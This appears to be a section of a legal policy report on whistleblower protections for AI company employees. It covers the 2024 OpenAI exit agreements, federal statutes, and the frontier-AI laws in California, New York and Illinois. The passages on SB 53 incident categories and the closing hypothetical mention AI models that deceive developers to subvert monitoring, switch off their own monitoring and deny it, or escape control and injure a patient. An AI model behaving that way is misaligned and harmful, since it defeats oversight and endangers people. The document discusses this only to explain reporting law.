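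Some readers found the letter short on evidence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was that Microsoft had reportedly released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at first, but later acknowledged small trials that a safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed. The lack of detail is only weak evidence that there was little to tell, because the signatories were still bound by the confidentiality obligations they were complaining about.

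### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers then filed a complaint about the agreements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, and followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected that the agreements were secret and that staff had to give up the financial awards Congress created for whistleblowers. OpenAI had by then withdrawn the non-disparagement terms, but the whistleblowers still wanted an investigation, pointing out that the SEC had penalised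 another company even though it had agreed to correct its contracts.

On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley, a long-standing advocate of whistleblower laws, wrote to Altman. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities. The last figure would have helped to show whether the consent rule had stopped anyone from reporting.

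Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action* (2024) reported that the SEC would not confirm receiving a complaint. As of December 2026, the SEC appears to have announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements. It may still have investigated, since it normally does so in confidence and does not have to announce that it has closed a case.

### What federal law covers

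For decades, federal law has protected people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but the main statute with that wording covers only government employees. It protects a scientist who tests AI models for a federal agency and warns of such a danger, even if no law has been broken. An engineer who builds those models at a private company usually has to rely on other protections.

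| Law | Does it reach a private AI company? | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | No | The SEC can fine the company and order changes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Rarely, until it registers its shares | No | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, special damages |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Yes, if the worker reports to the SEC | No | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
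| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Yes | Only a danger to workers | Reinstatement and back pay, if the Labor Department sues |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Yes | No | Immunity from trade-secret claims |
| Federal contractor law | If it has a federal contract or grant | Yes | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

Suppose an engineer at a private AI company learns that the company released a model without finishing its own tests for whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. No law required the tests. Whether the law protects her for reporting this depends on whom she tells and what else the company has done.

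SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule is not limited to listed companies, since its text, as quoted by National Law Review, begins "No person". In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required staff to give up whistleblower awards. The OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements did the same, which suggests that their complaint had a sound legal basis.

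A company can break the rule just by imposing such an agreement, even if the agreement never silences anyone. This matters because many people obey agreements that no court would enforce. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that broad non-disclosure agreements deter reporting because employees don't know the terms are unenforceable.

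The penalties vary widely. In the first case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC brought a record number of cases, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. Some critics argue that the SEC had no authority to adopt the rule, but National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) reports that a federal court in New York rejected a challenge.

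The SEC rule would have done little for Kokotajlo, because it protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities law violations. OpenAI could have exempted reports to the SEC from its agreement and still forbidden him to call the company reckless in a newspaper. Workers also cannot sue under the rule themselves.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The statutory text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* covers companies that have registered securities or must file regular reports with the SEC, and subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. In 2024 this included Google DeepMind, owned by the listed company Alphabet, but not OpenAI. Courts have generally not applied the law to staff working abroad, so it would seldom help someone at DeepMind's headquarters in London.

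In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protection to employees of a public company's private contractors. An OpenAI engineer who reported fraud connected with work for Microsoft might rely on this decision, but many lower courts have read it narrowly.

A worker is protected if she reasonably believes that she is reporting securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of an SEC rule. She can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The statute's remedies include reinstatement, back pay with interest and compensation for special damages, such as legal fees. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that she must show that her report contributed to her employer's decision to act against her, but does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. She normally has 180 days to complain to the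 Labor Department.

The Dodd-Frank Act protects staff in consumer finance. It also protects people who report securities violations, including those who work for private employers, but only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations and lost his job before he had contacted the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him.

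The ruling penalises workers who raise a concern internally first, as many companies encourage them to do. At a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley may still protect someone in Somers's position. At a private company, a worker who plans to use Dodd-Frank is safer writing to the SEC before or when she tells her manager.

An employee who qualifies can sue in federal court, usually within six years, and recover double back pay. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. A whistleblower could receive between $1.8 million and $5.4 million from an $18 million penalty, but would receive nothing from KBR's $130,000 penalty. Outsiders, including researchers who test models, can also receive awards, but only employees are protected from retaliation. Cleary Gottlieb reported in January 2026 that the Trump administration had continued to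 use federal award programmes.

The engineer with the unfinished tests has no securities violation to report unless her company misled its investors. Private companies can commit securities fraud too, so if hers told investors that it completed biological-weapons tests before every release, her safety report would also be a report of possible fraud. But engineers often do not know what their company has told its investors.

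**Workplace safety law.** The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 protects staff who complain about hazards at work. It requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards even where no specific standard exists, so a worker does not always have to name a broken rule. The Act protects a technician who reports dangerous wiring in a data centre, but not the engineer, because the people at risk from the model are members of the public. The technician has only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department, and if it declines to sue on her behalf, she cannot bring the federal claim herself.

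**Trade-secret immunity.** A worker who sends technical evidence to the government may fear that her employer will sue her for disclosing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity if she discloses the secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer suspects no violation, so she has no immunity. The statute also does not prohibit her employer from dismissing her.

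**Federal contractor law.** Two statutes protect employees of companies with federal contracts or grants, one for defence contracts and one for most others. Both protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if the danger breaks no law. Employees can report to Congress, an inspector general, certain other officials or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

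This is probably the engineer's best federal argument if her company has such a contract. Her employer would reply that the law exists to protect public money and that the danger has nothing to do with the contract. The wording supports her reading, since the phrase about danger does not mention a contract, but that reading is largely untested. Bills before Congress would give AI workers clearer protection.

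### When an AI company lists its shares

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, listed in June. OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary IPO papers that same month, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report* (2026) reported that Altman told staff he expected the company to go public within a year. OpenAI appears to have still been private as of early December.

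The main legal change is that Sarbanes-Oxley begins to apply. Filing a registration statement is generally not enough, because the duty to file regular reports starts when the statement takes effect. Anthropic (2026) stated on 26 October that its statement had not yet taken effect. Now that Anthropic is listed, an employee who tells her manager that the company has misled investors about its safety tests can claim protection without contacting the SEC, but an OpenAI employee who does the same probably can't.

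A dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation, even at a listed company. If Anthropic described its tests accurately and an employee thought them inadequate, Sarbanes-Oxley would not protect her. But a listed company must disclose its main risks to investors and update those disclosures regularly, so it makes more statements that a safety problem could make false. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, likewise describes the protection as limited to disclosures about securities or shareholder fraud and breaches of SEC rules.

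A listing also weakens the threat that OpenAI's agreements relied on. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Once employees can sell on an exchange, they no longer depend on sales that the company organises. A market price also makes the loss easier to prove if a company wrongly cancels someone's shares, whereas a court might consider the value of unlisted shares speculative. But a company can still dismiss a worker before the rest of her equity vests, and losing that equity may cost her more than losing her salary.

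### Going to the press

Most private-sector workers in the US are employed "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The First Amendment does not change this, because it restricts the government rather than private employers. A worker who talks to a journalist therefore needs a statute that protects her, but most federal whistleblower statutes list the people to whom she can report, and the list rarely includes journalists.

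Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with its financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect the auditors because it covers only reports to supervisors, federal authorities and Congress. They might have been protected if they had given the same information to the SEC.

Government employees have stronger rights. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), an air marshal had told a reporter that his agency was cancelling missions during a hijacking alert. The Supreme Court held that whistleblower law protected him because no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure.

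Private-sector workers also have some exceptions. Title VII can protect a reasonable public protest against discrimination at work. Labour law protects most non-supervisory staff when they act together over their working conditions, which can include speaking to the press. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board held in *McLaren Macomb* that an employer breaks the law merely by offering such staff an exit agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. On that reasoning, some of OpenAI's agreements may have been unlawful regardless of securities law.

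But a warning about a product is usually not about working conditions. In 1953, the Supreme Court allowed a broadcaster to dismiss technicians who had distributed handbills that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention their labour dispute. A group of engineers who publicly called a model unsafe for its users would face the same objection. They would have a better case if they also protested against orders to skip safety work or against threats to their equity.

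A company can't fire a former employee, but it can still sue her over confidential information or threaten her equity. The trade-secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor that learned how a company trained its best model could copy the work for a fraction of the cost. Trade-secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that lets staff discuss its methods freely may lose its legal rights to them.

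Saunders, who signed the Right to Warn letter, answers this in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by distinguishing trade secrets from the much broader category of confidential information. He defines trade secrets as information about how systems work that would help another organisation replicate them. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. The engineer could reveal that her company had skipped a test without explaining how it built the model. The line is less clear for test results, since competitors may learn from a high score how capable an unreleased model is.

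Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, because readers could use an accurate account of how to defeat a model's safeguards to misuse the model. This is a reason not to publish the details, but workers could still give them to a public authority in confidence. In 2024, however, no federal agency had general responsibility for receiving reports about dangerous AI models, and a worker whose concern did not involve a violation of the law had no obvious place to report it.

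Companies can also argue that secrecy makes internal debate more honest. Staff may hesitate to write down a half-formed worry if a colleague might publish it, and managers may stop asking for candid assessments. This is a serious objection to unrestricted leaking, since a company is harder to regulate if its staff don't record their doubts. But fear of the employer also discourages candour, and all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

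The letter's standard for going public was too vague to settle these conflicts. Each employee would decide what was "risk-related" and whether other processes had failed, which would make it hard for a company to plan. The EU's Whistleblower Directive sets clearer conditions for going public, but they apply only to breaches of law, and the letter's signatories wanted to warn about dangers that were still legal. Twenty-two organisations later made a similar point in a letter supporting Grassley's bill, which the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley quotes. They wrote that insiders' disclosures often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

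None of these arguments justifies a lifelong ban on criticism. A former employee can call a company reckless using only public facts, and Kokotajlo still had a duty to protect OpenAI's secrets after he refused to sign. The best defence of a non-disparagement agreement is that an adult may choose to sell her silence, for example for extra severance pay. But OpenAI's agreements put at risk equity that staff had already earned, so staff who signed to keep that equity would have given up their right to speak and received nothing new for it.

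## State laws for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois

The engineer whose company released a model without finishing its biological-weapons tests had very little protection under federal law. Any further protection depends on the state she works in. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to the state. California's law, SB 53, also protects some of the developers' staff. It is already in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

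Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI and reports that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

### Which companies SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For example, a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 2 × 10²⁵ to refine has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, so it is a frontier model. The developer must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power itself, so a start-up that makes small changes to someone else's model does not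 qualify.

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic information about each new model. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

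A framework describes how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it does about the results. Before SB 53, frameworks were voluntary, and a company that broke its own promises usually broke no law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so if the engineer works for one that promised to complete biological-weapons tests before every release, skipping those tests violates state law. She is then reporting illegal conduct, which most whistleblower statutes cover, and she may also gain the federal trade-secret immunity she lacked before.

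A company can limit this effect by promising less. SB 53 requires a framework to address ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased models, but lets the company decide what to commit to on each. An engineer whose employer promised only to "consider appropriate testing" would find it hard to identify a breach.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

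Much of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
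- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so a $2 billion drop in the developer's market value would not by itself reach the threshold.

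Some serious harms fall outside the definition. An autonomous cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and injured nobody would not meet the damage threshold. If a model killed 60 patients by recommending the wrong drug doses, the harm would be large enough, but bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct the definition covers, and 60 deaths in different hospitals might not count as a single incident.

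Bias is even further from what SB 53 covers. Suppose a hiring tool built on a frontier model unfairly rejected 400,000 women. Their lost earnings could well exceed $1 billion, but it would be a stretch to call wages from a job someone never got "property", and discrimination is not on the law's list of conduct. The developer would have nothing to report under SB 53, however many people the tool harmed.

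The legislature's findings help explain why it drew the line this way. In them, it referred to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. Discrimination was already illegal in California, whereas no state law dealt specifically with the risk of an AI model escaping its developer's control. But the ban on discrimination does not require companies to tell the state when they discover it. Now that Colorado has repealed its reporting duty, none of the main state AI laws requires such reports.

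### What a developer must report, and by when

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
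- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

One injured person is enough for the first and third kinds. But if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident, even though the thieves could misuse the model for years. An AI agent's escape from its test environment into another company's servers would not be one either if nobody was hurt, unless the agent also deceived its developer.

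The fourth kind requires no harm, which makes it the most useful as an early warning and the easiest to dispute. An agent that switches off its own monitoring and then denies it has clearly used deception. The developer is the first to judge whether that deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and this judgement matters for the agent incidents of 2026.

A frontier developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering it. On the form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police,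 within 24 hours.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office. The Office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

**Confidentiality.** Incident reports and reports from protected employees are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The legislature reasoned that publishing the reports could endanger the public or compromise the response to an incident. This reasoning makes sense for a report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards, but the exemption covers the entire report, so a journalist cannot get even the date.

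The first official figures are due on 1 January 2027. From then on, the Office must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employee reports. Both summaries must be anonymised, which may be difficult because so few companies train models of this size. Penalty cases and retaliation lawsuits go through the courts, so they could become public before either summary does.

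**Penalties.** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU's AI Office could fine it up to 3% of turnover under the amended AI Act. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A well-funded start-up that has trained a frontier model but has little revenue has the same duty to report, but the statute sets no fine for failing to do so.

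Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let companies comply with an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, which could matter for military work. It also does not apply where federal law preempts it, and some bills in Congress would do so.

### Which workers SB 53 protects

The new protection in SB 53 applies to "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The term plainly includes someone who tests models for biological-weapons capabilities and a security engineer who guards the weights. It is much less clear whether it includes a researcher who trains the model, a product manager who schedules its release or a lawyer who reviews the safety framework. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections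 in SB 53* calls the term's scope ambiguous.

The definition does not mention contractors or former employees. SB 1047, the broader AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks. AI companies often hire outside specialists to try to make their models fail before release, and those specialists may see dangers that permanent staff miss.

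A covered employee may report information if she has reasonable cause to believe it shows either a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She may report such a danger even if the company has broken no law. The danger can come from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including one too small for the incident-reporting duty.

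A covered employee is protected if she tells the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. She can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send their incident reports to that office. An employee who wants to warn the state about a danger that breaks no law should therefore go to the attorney general.

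A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents these disclosures. It therefore could not lawfully use an agreement like OpenAI's 2024 exit papers to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. But SB 53 does not ban agreements that forbid public criticism. Subject to other laws, a company could still ask a departing safety researcher to promise never to disparage it in a newspaper.

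Large developers must provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. To send monthly updates to an anonymous reporter, the company needs something like the secure inbox in the EU AI Office's tool.

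SB 53's reporting process meets only part of what the Right to Warn signatories asked for, because it can stay entirely inside the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. She may therefore lose her job for reporting a sincere but unreasonable fear of disaster.

Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a notice at work or in writing once a year. If a company sends the annual notice only to the employees it considers covered, staff will learn whom it includes before the question has to be argued in court.

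### Proving retaliation

Suppose the engineer is a covered employee who reports the skipped tests to the attorney general in March 2026, and the company dismisses her in May. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

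This is easier for her than proving retaliation under Title VII, but slightly harder than under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which presumes the link.

A whistleblower who sues the company can ask the court for an order against it while the case continues, which might put her back in her job. The court must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. It must also consider the effect on colleagues who might be afraid to speak. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. If the whistleblower wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

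The section does not list back pay or damages, but it preserves every other remedy in state law. The $1 million penalty for developers does not cover retaliation. A covered employee will therefore usually have to bring her own case, possibly combined with a claim under California's general whistleblower statute.

### The late amendments and Labor Code 1102.5

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* was also critical. A California Legislature analysis lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, and describes the protections for staff who report AI safety violations as "enhanced".

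Both descriptions are partly right. SB 53 removed no protections from employees outside the covered group, and it expressly preserves their right to report violations under Labor Code section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. This is the best answer to the criticism, but its strength depends on what the employee has seen.

Section 1102.5 protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the draft of California's frontier AI report, called the statute critical context missing from the draft. Smith (2026), a California employment lawyer, writes that the statute covers almost every employer and that employees need only a reasonable belief that the conduct they report is illegal.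 The statute also protects employees who refuse to do something illegal.

The burden of proof is the same as in SB 53. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint company's sales representative said he was fired after reporting an order to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade so that a shop could not return it. The California Supreme Court confirmed that an employee need only show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. A receptionist at an AI company who learns that it has failed to report a critical safety incident therefore has about the same protection as the head of its safety team.

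If there is no violation, protection depends on the engineer's job. Suppose her company never promised to run biological-weapons tests, so skipping them was legal. If she is responsible for assessing that risk, SB 53 protects her when she warns the attorney general. If she builds the model's user interface and learned about the tests informally, neither statute protects her. This result is hard to justify, because a warning about a possible mass-casualty weapon is no less valuable when it comes from someone in another department. The requirement of reasonable cause already deals with badly informed reports, though the narrow definition gives the company some assurance that the people making these claims understand the subject.

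Covered employees face the same gap in protection when the danger they report is too small to be a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53. A safety researcher who believes that a model encourages teenagers to harm themselves may have an urgent concern that doesn't meet that definition. To be protected, she would need to point to a law that her company was breaking.

Section 1102.5 works well for reports of bias. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act prohibits discrimination in hiring, and state regulations that took effect in October 2025 confirm that the ban covers automated tools. An employee in California who reports that her company's software illegally screens out women can therefore rely on section 1102.5 and doesn't need to bring her case under a law about catastrophes. California does not require the company to report the bias, so her report may be the only one the authorities receive.

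The Institute for Law & AI explains that SB 53's whistleblower provisions are part of the California Labor Code and govern only employment contracts under Californian law. An employee in the London office of a San Francisco company may therefore lack the rights of a California colleague who works on the same model.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the Act's original text, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It also narrowed the group of large developers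 by adopting a revenue test in place of the original test based on computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Legislators did keep a shorter deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. The final version gives companies 72 hours and also requires them to report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The second change may be more important because it makes companies report while they are still investigating. If they had to be certain, they could delay the report by prolonging the investigation.

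New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

New York is also setting up more specialised supervision than California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee incident reporting, and large developers must register with it by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit, ASSET. Its work covers the RAISE Act, digital scams, privacy and, from June 2027, new rules to protect children who use chatbots, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy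 threats* (2026).

### New York's Labor Law 740

The RAISE bill as first proposed included employee protections, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, already gives AI workers broader rights than SB 53.

New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* allows an employee to report any employer conduct that she reasonably believes breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger does not have to threaten 50 people, and she does not have to work in risk management. The section also covers former employees and individual independent contractors. It applies whether or not the report was part of the worker's job, which avoids the dispute in federal discrimination law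 over staff who are paid to find problems.

The engineer with the unfinished tests would therefore have a good claim in New York even if her company had promised nothing and she worked on the user interface. A contractor hired to attack the model or a safety researcher worried about teenagers would also have a good claim. An analyst who reports that her employer's own hiring tool discriminates would rely on the part about breaches of law, since unfair rejection seldom endangers health or safety.

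The main trap is the order in which she reports. Before going to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. She can skip this step if:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to the public
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence
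- the practice could be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to someone
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act

Neither California nor the EU's Whistleblower Directive has such a requirement. Reporting internally first can help because a supervisor can stop a release the same day, while an agency may need weeks to understand the problem. But an employee who relies on the exceptions has to guess how a court will later see her situation. For example, an engineer who thinks a model could help someone make a weapon may regard the danger as serious, but whether it was "imminent" would depend on facts she cannot know.

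Retaliation includes threats, demotion and attempts to harm a former employee's prospects elsewhere. It also includes reporting or threatening to report a worker's suspected immigration status, a concern in an industry that employs many people on visas. The worker has two years to sue, compared with the 180 days she normally has under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and can ask for a jury. She can win reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees, as well as punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. The employer has a defence if it acted for other reasons, and the section does not require it to prove those reasons by clear and convincing evidence. If her case had no basis in law or fact, the court can order her to pay the employer's legal costs.

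*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes a September 2026 alert from Attorney General James. The alert asked anyone with inside knowledge of an AI company to submit reports through her office's secure portal, anonymously if they wished. It named no company or investigation. Her office listed several laws it might enforce, including the RAISE Act, the federal law against computer hacking, and a state law requiring reasonable data security.

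If an AI worker accepted the invitation and went straight to the portal without telling a supervisor, section 740 would not protect that disclosure unless an exception applied. Anonymity would help only as long as her employer could not identify her. Unless an exception clearly applies, it is safer to raise the concern with a supervisor in writing, keep a copy, and go to the attorney general if the company does not fix the problem in a reasonable time.

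### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in mid-2026. Capitol News Illinois quotes him as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws. The Illinois reporting duty therefore does not cover bias either.

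The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The period starts when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. As in California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The fines are the same as New York's.

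Illinois's main addition is an independent audit. From January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks and the Act's other transparency rules. The auditor must have unredacted access to all necessary material, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor may find a skipped test that no employee was willing to report, but annual audits are too infrequent to catch an incident within 72 hours.

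The enacted Illinois text on the internal reporting channel is almost word for word California's, including the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists enhanced internal reporting obligations for whistleblowers among the Illinois law's distinctive features. Illinois did make one improvement, adding the emergency management agency to the authorities that a covered employee can safely contact.

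On its own, though, this part of the Act would do little for someone who had lost her job. It omits California's rules on the burden of proof, injunctions and legal fees. The Act also creates no private right to sue and sets no fine for retaliation. Workers can instead sue under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which protects any employee who tells a supervisor or a government agency about a practice that she believes in good faith either breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or the public. She does not have to tell her employer first.

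SB 315 also added a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against an employee for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the new AI law. The Act's general rules on reporting violations and dangers specify who must receive the report, but this sentence does not, so an employee could argue that it protects her even if she tells a newspaper. No other law discussed so far gives private-sector AI workers in the US such a broad right to go public about safety, and courts may be reluctant to find one in a sentence this short. An employee would also be safer with evidence of an actual violation, because the sentence does not mention employees who only believe that one occurred.

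The Illinois Act also contains a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports from the state's freedom of information law, but identifies them as reports made under Section 30, which does not concern employees, instead of Section 20, which contains the whistleblower provisions. Other exemptions would probably keep a whistleblower's name out of public records, but a worker deciding whether to reveal her identity to the state might reasonably want a stronger assurance.

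### One incident in three states

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours, including when the company reasonably believes one has occurred | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
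| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can safely report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees, if the risk is catastrophic | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Any employee |
| Employer must hear first | No | Usually, before a report to a public body | No |

Suppose a large developer has offices in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers see logs suggesting that one of its agents escaped their control and disabled equipment in a hospital, injuring a patient. They confirm it on Wednesday 10 March.

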